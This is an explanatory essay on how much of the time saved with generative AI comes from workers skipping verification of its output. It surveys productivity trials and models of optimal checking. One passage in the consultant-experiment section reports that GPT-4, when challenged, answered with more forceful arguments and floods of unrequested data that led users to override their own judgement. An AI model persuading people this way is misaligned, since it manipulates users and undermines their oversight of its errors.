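# How much measured AI productivity gain comes from dropped human verification

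## What a time-saved figure counts and where checking comes in

Generative AI tools draft program code, clinical notes, legal briefs and replies to customers that people used to write from scratch. Economists, computer scientists and employers have tried to measure how much working time this saves, usually by timing people on similar tasks with and without the tool. The results vary widely. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), by the independent researcher Solomon Lijo, compares some of the best-known ones. Programmers who used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a small, bounded task in 56% less time, participants in a writing experiment took 40% less time, and experienced open-source developers took 19% more.

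Time saved here means the share of unaided working time that a worker avoids by using AI, counted up to when they hand the work over. Checking, or verification, is any human effort to find out whether a piece of work is right before someone uses it. Checking takes time, so a worker who checks less finishes sooner, and the time measurement alone doesn't show whether they saved time by checking less or by typing less.

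In Lijo's thought experiment, two analysts use the same AI model to write a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, a job that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the figures against the filings, corrects two that are wrong, and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other skims the draft and sends it off after six. Measured by time spent on the brief, the careful analyst saved 62% and the careless one 93%. Lijo prefers what he calls a ledger view, which follows both ways of working until somebody uses the result. On that view, the faster analyst's extra twenty-eight minutes are so far only a provisional saving, because whoever runs into the two wrong figures will lose time to them.

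### The stages of an assisted task

An assisted task has roughly six stages. The worker instructs the AI, waits for it, reads the draft, checks it, fixes what is wrong and hands over the result. Reading and checking are separate stages because a worker can read a draft without checking it, as the six-minute analyst did. After the hand-over, a colleague, client, patient or customer encounters any escaped error, meaning an error still present when the worker hands over the work.

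Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) observed these stages directly for *Reading Between the Lines*. They recorded 21 programmers using the August 2022 version of Copilot, which suggested a few lines of code at a time, and had them label their own recordings afterwards. Verifying suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while waiting took 4.2%. Waiting can now take much longer because coding agents work through a whole request by themselves. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described some runs of 15 to 25 minutes.

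The stages do not always come in order, either. The programmers in the 2022 recordings often accepted a suggestion first and thought about it later. They went on to edit 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified before accepting. Mozannar and colleagues describe this as a debt that tends to catch up with the programmer. In their sessions, that happened within minutes, while the programmer was still being recorded. When a worker hands over work before checking it, any later checking or fixing falls outside the measured time.

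Most productivity studies stop measuring at or near the point when the worker hands over the work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, list the usual measures: tasks completed per worker-hour, average handling time, completion speed, and average quality at a fixed time. None of these changes if a task comes back for correction a month later. The trial behind the 19% slowdown, run by the research organisation METR, has one of the more thorough designs. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers report the time they spent on 246 tasks, both before and after code review. In code review, a colleague inspects a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) before it goes in. The reported time therefore included repairs that a reviewer asked for, but not the reviewer's own time.

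Company records can leave out even more. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, matched the AI usage of 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with their commits, the saved changes to the code. They point out that commit counts don't measure code quality or work such as review and design, and that their data don't include the engineers' own time, which is the larger cost.

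The speedup reported from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, depends heavily on which stages are counted. As Lijo recounts, OpenAI's announcement said frontier models worked at roughly 100 times the speed of human experts, but that figure counts only the time the model runs. When the GDPval paper also includes the time an expert spends reviewing each draft and redoing the failures, the speedup for GPT-5 falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

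### What a check does

Checking takes time whether or not it turns up an error, and when it does, the worker has to fix the error and check again. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, contrasts checking with writing in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an essay republished by the Kansas Press Association. A writer generally knows when a draft is finished, but a checker doesn't know whether an error exists or what it would look like, and so has no obvious point at which to stop. Feigh compares the work to airport screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones.

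Unaided work includes a good deal of checking. An analyst who copies a revenue figure from a filing has to look at the filing. Once an AI supplies the figure, looking at the filing becomes a separate step that the analyst can skip.

Checking also doesn't catch everything. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), researchers asked people to judge AI outputs for which the researchers already knew the correct verdict. The most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, slightly less often than an AI judge (65.3%).

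People working without AI make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with their actual accuracy. In a field experiment with management consultants that Lijo re-examines, the researchers picked a task that they expected GPT-4 to handle badly. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 71% for those using GPT-4 and 60% for those who also received an overview of prompting. The harm from AI on this task is the difference between 84.5% and those lower rates. On another task, AI could improve accuracy by catching mistakes that the worker would have missed.

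### Four fates of a check

When AI arrives in a workflow, each existing check is kept, made cheaper, moved or dropped.

People keep a check when they inspect the AI's draft as they would have inspected their own or a colleague's. An executive assistant told Feigh that she now sets aside time to check AI-drafted itineraries and briefings because she has found enough problems in them. Such habits seem common. In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*) asked members of the American public an open question about checking. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never do.

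Checking can take less effort and still give the same assurance, for instance when the draft links each figure to its source or an automatic test runs on every change. Fahn and Li, writing about how firms adapt to AI, argue that reading code line by line no longer scales when machines write it. They say well-run teams have moved verification earlier, into specifications, constraints and tests. Somebody still has to decide what those tests should cover, though that may not be the person whose time is being measured.

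A moved check goes to another person or to a machine. A worker who passes on an unread draft leaves a colleague to find the mistakes, and shifts some of the risk to that colleague. Shifted risk is the expected cost of errors that moves from the worker whose time is measured to someone else. When the check moves to a machine, asking for it is easily confused with having it done. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers working with a coding agent on an unfamiliar codebase. The groups that most often asked the agent to check its own work spent the least time testing it themselves. This result describes only the ten people observed, but it is a reason to count requests to the agent separately from developers' own testing, as Qiao and colleagues do.

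Some checks are skipped altogether. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report from a global survey that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This is compatible with the 75% who told Kelley and colleagues that they check at least sometimes, because a person can check on most days and still have let something through. Neither figure measures the share of work that goes out unchecked. Lockey and Gillespie cite Deloitte Australia as an example of the consequences. It apologised after a A$440,000 report for the federal government turned out to contain several AI-generated errors.

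A worker can save time by doing a check faster, passing it to someone else or dropping it. The check is lost only if it is dropped, but all three shorten the time of the worker under study, so a reader can't tell from the time saved which one happened. A check that is passed on can also end up dropped without anyone deciding to drop it, if the sender relies on the recipient to check and the recipient assumes the sender already has.

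### Why people drop checks

One cause is over-trust, the belief that the AI errs less often than it does. Some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed had checked everything at first and stopped as their confidence grew. Others saw no need to check because they thought the AI draws on the whole internet. The first group did not necessarily over-trust the AI, because their checks may have given them an accurate sense of how often it errs.

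Over-trust is a mistaken belief about how reliable a machine is. It is close to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, but a person who knows the machine's error rate might still have that habit. The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots and industrial process operators. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating most of a process leaves the operator with tiring monitoring work and rare, crucial interventions for which the operator is out of practice. In a later experiment, pilots received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine. All of them shut it off, though they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced power to idle.

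*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security holes in software, describes two kinds of error that researchers in this field distinguish. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. According to the paper's literature review, explanations of an AI's answer can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying the answer is easy compared with solving the task alone.

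Something similar happens when AI helps people judge AI. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what looks like the study behind the 62.5% figure. Overall accuracy hardly changed when raters had an AI assistant, at 61.7% with one model and 64.5% with another. But on the cases the AI got wrong, the share of errors people caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy didn't show this loss because raters did better on the cases the AI got right.

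Reviewers also skip checks because they have too much work, even when they have no bias. In Bartolucci and Vivo's mathematical model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and examines it only if that chance exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when delaying the rest of the queue does more harm, and falls when errors do more harm or review is better at finding them. In one of their worked examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold climbs from about 11% to about 33%. The reviewer then approves drafts with a one-in-four chance of error without examining them, just when more drafts need checking. Real reviewers may behave differently. Tate and Yang (2026), in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, worry about a slower version of the problem, in which expert reviewers resign and more junior colleagues, who trust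 the AI more readily, sign off its work quickly.

The remaining cause is a deliberate decision to remove a check. An employer may remove a review step from a procedure, or a worker may decide that a task doesn't need one. Several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents decided against checking because they used AI only for unimportant things, or because they used it to be quick and saw checking as an extra step. Such a decision can be sound. Lijo had a small AI model draft 140 financial briefs, found no errors, and concluded that he could have dropped the review at the stakes he had set. He could reach that conclusion only because someone had counted the errors.

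### Three readings of the savings

People who look at the same productivity figures draw three different conclusions from them.

Some hold that part of the time saved is lost later to repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo illustrate this with invented but reasonable numbers. A task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but in 15% of drafts the reviewer misses an error that later takes a long time to repair. Counting the repairs, the average is 0.85 hours. A study that measured time only up to the hand-over would report a saving of 50%, when the true saving is 15%. Waiting times may even get worse, because a few very long repairs delay all the tasks queued behind them.

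Others hold, with good evidence, that the savings are real and that quality holds up or improves. In the writing experiment Lijo lists, the participants who needed 40% less time also earned grades 18% higher. Consultants on tasks that suited the AI were 25% faster and scored at least 30% higher on quality. Less skilled customer service workers resolved 30% more cases per hour, and the quality of their work also improved. Widespread skipping of useful checks is unlikely to explain these results. However, grades given at hand-over don't capture errors found later, and the studies measure quality differently.

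On the third reading, people do check, and the checking uses up the time saved. Wilkins (2026) gives the popular version in a news story, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, taking Feigh's essay to show that AI is more trouble than it is worth. Feigh is more careful. She writes that the effort of verifying often offsets the gains, and that the studies she cites do not establish a universal verification "tax".

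The most commonly cited evidence here is the METR trial, in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the slowdown to tasks that were unfamiliar to the AI, so that instructing it and verifying its work took more time than it saved. But checking accounted for only part of the added time. Becker and colleagues found that developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they list the developers' deep familiarity with their own code among the likely causes of the slowdown. The tools also date from early 2025, which makes them old for this field. According to Lijo, METR's follow-up later that year pointed to an 18% time saving among returning developers. Lijo draws no conclusion from this because there were only nine of them and METR itself warned of selection problems;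 by then, some developers refused to work without AI.

These readings can each be right for different kinds of work. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, expects AI to speed up work where errors do little harm and the output is easy to test. He argues that the burden of verification can outweigh the benefit when mistakes are serious and correctness is hard to observe.

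## How to separate faster work from skipped checking

A researcher has to measure errors as well as time to find out how much of the time saved came from skipped checking. Lijo proposes measuring both on finished work, for people working with and without AI.

### Time saved, extra errors and a break-even cost

Let T_A be the time a worker spends on a task with AI, and T_B the time without it, each counted from receiving the task to handing over the result. Writing E for the average over many tasks and workers, the time saved is

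τ = 1 − E[T_A] / E[T_B]

The careless analyst's 93%, for instance, is 1 − 6/90. Because τ divides one average by another, long tasks count for more than short ones. This makes τ useful to a manager who wants to know how many of the team's hours AI saved. Researchers who instead average each task's percentage change can get a different answer, sometimes with the opposite sign. In an example Lijo constructs, AI makes the typical task 10.5% slower but cuts total hours by 10.4%, because it helps most on long tasks.

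The other measurement is of escaped errors. Pr(D_A) is the probability that a finished piece of assisted work contains an error that an independent audit would find, and Pr(D_B) is the same probability for unaided work. The excess escaped errors are

δ = Pr(D_A) − Pr(D_B)

Lijo defines an error as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure, a failing test or an invented citation. A negative δ means the assisted work had fewer errors.

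If AI saves time and adds no errors, it is better on both measures, and if it costs time and adds errors, it is worse on both. Otherwise someone has to weigh minutes against errors. Lijo doesn't want to set that price himself, since a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. He instead calculates the break-even error cost, which is the downstream cost of one escaped error at which the time saved is exactly cancelled:

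λ* = τ · E[T_B] / δ

The numerator is the number of minutes saved per task. Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Then λ* is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes, and AI saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with. When AI makes work slower but lets fewer errors through, τ and δ are both negative, and AI saves time overall only if an error would have taken longer than λ* to deal with.

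Health economists compare treatments in the same way. They divide a new treatment's extra cost by the extra health it brings, then compare this incremental cost-effectiveness ratio with a threshold for what is worth paying. Lijo replaces money with minutes and health outcomes with escaped errors, and claims only that substitution as new.

The ratio counts everyone's minutes equally, so it can hide risk shifted from one person to another. If an escaped error in the example takes 500 minutes of a client's time, AI saves a net three minutes per task on average, but the worker gains 18 minutes and the client loses 15.

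### The share of a saving due to skipped checking

The break-even cost puts a price on errors without splitting up the minutes. To split them, a researcher also needs the saving at equal quality, meaning the time saved when the worker checks and repairs the AI's draft until it contains no more errors than unaided work would. Then

share due to skipped checking = (measured saving − saving at equal quality) / measured saving

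This formula is a new construction, introduced here for the purpose. Neither Lijo nor any of the trials discussed below uses it.

In Lijo's example, the brief takes 90 minutes by hand, 34 minutes with AI and a full check, and six minutes with AI and no check. The analyst who didn't check therefore has a measured saving of 84 minutes. If the checked brief is as accurate as one written by hand, the saving at equal quality is 56 minutes. The other 28 minutes, a third of the measured saving, come from not checking, and include the time it would have taken to correct the two wrong figures.

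The example also shows that the break-even value λ* depends on what skimming is compared with. Suppose every AI draft contained errors like these, so that δ for unchecked briefs was 1, and each flawed brief took an hour of the client's time. Skimming would save the analyst 84 minutes per brief compared with writing by hand, which is more than the client would lose. Compared with using AI and checking the draft, it would save only 28 minutes, which is less than the client would lose. A high λ* relative to unaided work therefore doesn't justify skipping the check.

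The share can be zero even when people have dropped some checks. Someone who stops inspecting drafts that never contain errors loses nothing, and the formula counts the time saved as a real gain.

The share exceeds one when fixing the assisted work to match the unaided standard would take longer than doing the task by hand. If the brief had taken 100 minutes in total with a proper check and repair, instead of 34, the saving at equal quality would have been minus 10 minutes. The share would have been 94/84, or about 1.1, meaning that lower quality accounted for more than the whole measured saving.

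The share cannot always be computed, most often because nobody timed the fully checked version. The formula also fails if AI saved no time, because it then divides by zero or a negative number. If AI saved very little time, small measurement errors can change the result greatly. A worker may also be unable to recognise the AI's errors, and then no amount of checking by that worker would bring the draft up to the unaided standard.

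### A task that GPT-4 handled badly

The best-known case of people working faster and making more mistakes is a 2023 field experiment with 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 373 worked on a business case like those the firm uses in job interviews. They used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise a fictional chief executive on which brand had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to get it wrong even when given all the material.

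Lijo used the published averages to work out the break-even error costs:

| Group | Correct | Average time | Time saved | Extra wrong answers | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min | 6.8 min (18%) | 13.9 points | about 49 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 min | 11.5 min (30%) | 24.5 points | about 47 min |

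GPT-4 was worth using on this case only if someone could notice and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 48 minutes, roughly a quarter longer than the whole task took by hand. It is hard to believe anyone could do that so quickly when the recommendation is about which brand a company should back.

A client might also find the errors harder to notice. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence on a ten-point scale. Among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after adjusting for differences between participants.

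Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied too heavily on the AI. That may be right, but the results don't prove that over-trust was the cause. As Lijo points out, people who over-trust an AI would finish sooner and make more mistakes, but so would people who knew exactly how often it was wrong and thought a mistake would do them little harm. The company in the case was fictional, so no client stood to lose anything.

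The consultants in the top 20% earned a favourable note to their supervisors, and those in the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counts towards bonuses. There was no reward for speed. They had a reason to get the answer right, but they may still have valued their own time more than a slightly better chance of a good note, so the incentives don't settle whether they skipped checking.

Some of these consultants may have checked the AI's answer and been talked out of their doubts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants from the same firm, the same number that had GPT-4 for this case. When they challenged the AI's analysis, it produced more forceful arguments instead of a reconsidered answer. *Validating LLM Output?*, from MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the replies could include large amounts of unrequested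 data, enough to make users override their own judgement. An error that gets through this way isn't due to a skipped check, and requiring people to question the AI wouldn't necessarily have stopped it.

The experiment's software logged every prompt and reply, but the log doesn't show whether a consultant reread the interview notes. Lijo suggests isolating over-trust by telling some participants how often the AI gets this kind of task wrong, or by varying the consequences they face for a mistake.

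We also can't compute the share of the time saved that came from skipped checking, because nobody measured how long consultants with GPT-4 would have needed to be right 84.5% of the time. If five more minutes with the interview notes would have been enough for the group that received the overview, the share would be 5 out of 11.5 minutes, or 43%. If that group would have had to redo the whole case by hand after using GPT-4, the share would be about 330%. The published data are compatible with both possibilities.

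### Trials in which quality held up or improved

The other 385 consultants did work that suited GPT-4, and about two thirds of them had access to it. They developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 short assignments, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 reached the last assignment 27.6% sooner than the control group, or 22.5% sooner if they had also received the overview. Graders who didn't know who had used AI also gave them better marks. Dell'Acqua and colleagues later had design students with footwear experience grade the answers again, and the advantage grew, which makes it less likely that fluent writing had fooled the business students who graded first. But the marks are for qualities such as creativity and persuasiveness, so they don't give a value for δ.

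The writing experiment has better evidence of what people did with the AI's drafts. In early 2023, Noy and Zhang (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*) gave 453 professionals tasks such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and let half of them use ChatGPT. The control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. The researchers saved a snapshot of each text every minute, which showed roughly when someone pasted in a draft and how long that person kept working on it.

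A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and they mostly made superficial changes. People who stayed active longer after pasting didn't get better grades, and ChatGPT users as a whole scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output.

Participants who used AI gave their texts little of the attention that writing without it involves, yet experienced professionals who graded the texts blind preferred them to the unaided ones. If those grades are the measure of quality, skipped checking accounts for almost none of the productivity gain.

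The tasks in Noy and Zhang's experiment didn't require precise facts. They considered adding such a requirement but decided it would make the tasks artificial or the grading too expensive. They expect fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs. A report with an invented statistic could have earned a good grade if the evaluators didn't notice the statistic was invented.

The Copilot trial made checking a condition for finishing. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy web server and stopped the clock only when the code passed twelve automatic tests. Participants could see the tests but not change them. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours,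 so everyone had a strong reason to skip steps.

Programmers in Peng and colleagues' Copilot study couldn't skip the twelve tests, so the 56% time saving is at equal quality for any error those tests detect. Some of the saving could still come from skipped checks for security holes, or for code that a colleague would struggle to maintain. Peng and colleagues didn't examine code quality, and they note that it could fall if programmers pay less attention to what Copilot suggests.

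*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 92 physicians read written cases and answered questions about how they would manage the patient. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Both groups were told to put quality ahead of finishing every case, which may have encouraged the GPT-4 group to take the extra time.

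There is no time saving here to divide up, and λ* can't be calculated because the scores are rubric points, not error rates. Goh and colleagues awarded points for good answers but deducted none for wrong ones. The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, adds ratings of potential harm. Graders rated 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it as potentially causing severe harm, so the better scores don't seem to have come with more dangerous advice.

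The two extra minutes could have gone on checking, or equally on typing questions and reading replies. The GPT-4 group still scored 5.4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for time spent, so a slower pace is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The researchers suggest adding a group asked to pause and reconsider without AI, which would show how much of the benefit comes from thinking for longer.

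### Designs that could measure the share

A blind audit of finished work from both groups gives δ. As Lijo notes, an audit that misses the same fraction of errors in both groups makes the difference look smaller but can't create one. The audit can mislead if it catches one kind of error better than another. For instance, an auditor who looks for clumsy sentences will find a larger share of human errors than of AI errors.

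Researchers can also plant errors in the AI's drafts, so they know the draft error rate and can count how many errors people catch. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) comes close to this. Participants answered questions about a video with no AI, with a helpful AI or with one that gave deceptive answers. With the deceptive AI, the time saving shrank to 24.1% for long videos and became a 1.5% slowdown for short ones. The paper suggests that some participants grew suspicious and spent time verifying, but it did not measure how they spent their time.

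Researchers can tell a skipped check from a failed one only if they record the checking itself. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged whether AI-generated answers about articles were correct, and the software recorded whether they opened the supporting material. In the group given the full source document, the researchers excluded any article for which a participant never opened it, and they replaced participants who had two or more exclusions. This makes sense for comparing how well different kinds of supporting material work, but a study of skipped checking would need to keep those participants.

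Lijo planted errors and recorded which figures were checked, but his reviewer was an AI model, so his results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer received financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up any figure in the original filing. In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up seven fewer figures on average and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up the relevant line, so every error it missed came from a skipped check. Because Lijo changed only what the reviewer believed about the error rate, he could attribute the difference to over-trust, which was not possible in the consultant experiment.

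The most direct way to measure the time saved at equal quality is to add a third group that uses AI and has to check its output. In the consultant experiment, this group would have used GPT-4 and then tested its recommendation against the interview notes before submitting it. If 84.5% of them had been right, matching the group without AI, their average time would have shown the saving at equal quality. A lower percentage would have meant that the required check was too light. If the percentage had been higher, the check was heavier than necessary and would overstate the share of the measured gain that came from skipped checking.

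Researchers could solve that problem by comparing several groups that do different amounts of checking. Lijo varied the number of look-ups by his AI reviewer, which caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. People can treat a compulsory check as a formality, so researchers would also need to record whether participants read the material.

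The table shows how far the existing experiments go.

| Study | Judgement of finished work | Errors known in advance | Record of checking | Compulsory checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues, badly handled task | Right or wrong, marked by consultants | None planted, but a task chosen to defeat GPT-4 | Prompts and replies only | No |
| Noy and Zhang | Blind grades without fact-checking | No | Snapshots of the text every minute | No |
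| Peng and colleagues | Twelve automatic tests | No | Log of test runs | Passing the tests, in both groups |
| Goh and colleagues | Blind scores on a rubric | No | Time per case only | No |
| *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* | Accuracy of answers | Yes | Time only | No |
| Lijo, AI reviewer | Automatic audit | Yes | Every look-up | Fixed numbers of look-ups, in one part |

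None of the experiments on people required a group using AI to check its output to the standard of work done without AI. Noy and Zhang instead fixed the time at 15 minutes per task for a fifth of their participants and compared the grades. ChatGPT users scored about a third of a standard deviation higher, but the group was too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

An employer could get a rough estimate without running an experiment by drawing a random sample of finished AI-assisted work, paying someone competent to check and repair it to the standard of unaided work, and recording how long that takes. The brief that the analyst skimmed in six minutes should take about 28 minutes to check and repair, or somewhat longer if the person doing it had to learn the task first.

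## How much checking is worth doing as AI improves

Whether those 28 minutes of checking are well spent depends on how often such drafts are wrong and how much trouble a wrong figure causes. If only one draft in ten thousand contained an error, few employers would pay someone to spend half an hour checking each. Lijo's mathematical model of this decision gives the best checking time for an AI with a given error rate and shows what happens to the finished work as that rate falls.

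### The best checking time

In the model, an AI draft contains at most one error that matters. The draft error rate, q, is the probability that it contains one. The worker searches the draft for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

Bernard Koopman worked out this formula for the US Navy in the 1940s. It describes someone who searches steadily without any idea where the target is. If κ is 5, the worker finds 63% of errors in the first five minutes, 63% of the remaining ones in the next five, and so on. Each minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before, and no amount of checking finds them all.

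An error that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair. An escaped error costs c minutes, which is more than R, and often somebody else has to spend them. Lijo assumes that the worker cares about everyone's minutes equally and wants the lowest expected total:

V + q · [s(V) · R + (1 − s(V)) · c]

Instructing the AI and waiting for it take the same time however long the worker checks, so they don't affect the decision.

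The best V follows from asking whether one more minute is worth it. After V minutes, the probability that the draft contains an error the worker hasn't found is q · exp(−V/κ). Another minute finds that error with a probability of about 1/κ, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The worker should therefore carry on as long as

q · exp(−V/κ) · (c − R) / κ > 1

and stop when the probability of an unfound error has fallen to

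q† = κ / (c − R)

Solving for V gives the best checking time, V* = κ · ln(q/q†). If q is already below q†, the worker shouldn't check at all.

In Lijo's worked example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold q† is then 5/590, about 0.85%. The formulas give the following results for different AI models:

| Draft error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Finished work with an error |
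|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

### Why better AI makes work faster but not cleaner

When the draft error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the worker saves 17 minutes of checking per draft, but the last column shows that, surprisingly, the finished work contains as many errors as before. This is because the worker always stops checking at the same remaining risk, and a better AI only gets them there sooner. Quality improves only once the error rate drops below 0.85%, where nobody checks and the finished work is exactly as accurate as the drafts.

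Checking time also falls with the logarithm of the error rate. Each tenfold drop in the error rate saves the same 2.3κ minutes, or 11.5 minutes in the example, as long as the rate stays above the threshold. If the stakes are high enough to put the threshold below 0.1%, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves as much checking time as going from 90% to 99%, though it adds only a tenth as many percentage points to a benchmark score.

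Making drafts easier to check improves quality. If clearer links to the sources halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would fall to 0.42%. With an AI that errs in 10% of drafts, the worker would check for 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3 and let through half as many errors. With an AI that errs in 1%, the worker would check for 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because they would now find more errors per minute. Gérard Cachon, a professor at the Wharton School, similarly argues in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes.

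The threshold depends on how long checking takes and how much time an escaped error loses, not on how accurate people were before they had AI. Suppose they used to make an error in 0.5% of briefs. A worker who follows Lijo's rule lets an error through in 0.85%, and would have to check a draft with a 10% chance of error for another 2.6 minutes to match the old standard. Those 2.6 minutes count as time saved by skipping checks, because the saving at equal quality excludes them. But skipping them is the right decision if an escaped error loses ten hours. A measured gain can therefore include some skipped checking even if nobody was careless.

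### What over-trust costs

A worker who underestimates the AI's error rate can lose time overall by checking too little. If 30% of the AI's drafts contain an error but the worker believes only 3% do, the worker checks each draft for 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and spends slightly less time on repairs because they find fewer errors. These changes save 12.3 minutes of working time per draft. But 8.5% of the finished work now contains an error instead of 0.85%, and the additional errors lose an average of 45.8 minutes per draft later on, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

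A worker who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is loses κ · (m − 1 − ln m), as long as they still do some checking. If the AI in the example erred in only 5% of drafts, a worker who believed the rate was 0.5% would skip the check entirely and lose about 16 minutes per draft.

Overestimating the AI's error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A worker who believes the AI errs ten times more often than it does loses 7 minutes per draft, nearly all of it on checks that find little. Workers who are unsure of the error rate should therefore guess high.

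People seem to put in less effort when they have a better AI. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead author of the consultant study, in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI of different quality. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI were more alert and more critical. This alone doesn't show over-trust, because Lijo's model also recommends less checking when the AI is better. To show over-trust, a study would have to find that people cut their effort by more than the improvement justified. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a theoretical model to argue that such misperceptions determine whether a more capable AI leads to better joint results.

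### Which results depend on the assumptions

The conclusion about over-trust is the most robust. Whatever the relationship between checking time and errors found, someone who thinks errors are rarer has less reason to spend another minute looking. Lijo proves that over-trust can never make the work slower or leave fewer errors in it. He also tried two other detection curves, one where errors are found either early or only after a very long time, and one where the search starts slowly. Over-trust made work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons and changed nothing in the other.

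The rate of escaped errors does not stay at 0.85% under these changes. With the other curves, it drifts as the AI improves, and checking time no longer follows the logarithm. The rate also changes if the worker stops at the first error instead of reading to the end. In that case, 0.60% of the finished work contains an error when the AI errs in 30% of drafts, 0.77% when it errs in 10% and 0.84% when it errs in 2%. Slightly more errors escape with a better AI because the worker gives up looking only on drafts where no error has turned up, and a better AI produces more of those.

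A more serious problem is that κ may rise as errors become rarer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so verifying very accurate output can take more work. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 3%, but the worker's attention slips and κ doubles to 10 minutes. The threshold then doubles to 1.7%. The best response is to check for 5.7 minutes, which lets through twice as many errors as with the worse AI. Nobody has measured κ for people at several error rates, so the size of this effect in office work is unclear.

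Lijo also keeps the size of the task fixed. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, verification effort grows in proportion to the amount of output, and a better AI lowers only the effort per unit. The two models are compatible, because a programmer whose agent errs less often may spend less time checking a change of a given size and then ask for changes ten times as long. Automatic tests and formal proofs are the exception to this proportional growth, because a machine can apply them to output of any length with little human effort.

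### A test with an AI reviewer

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions in the experiment where an AI reviewer looked up figures from company filings. He used quarterly reports filed after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did all the reviewing in the experiment's 540 sessions.

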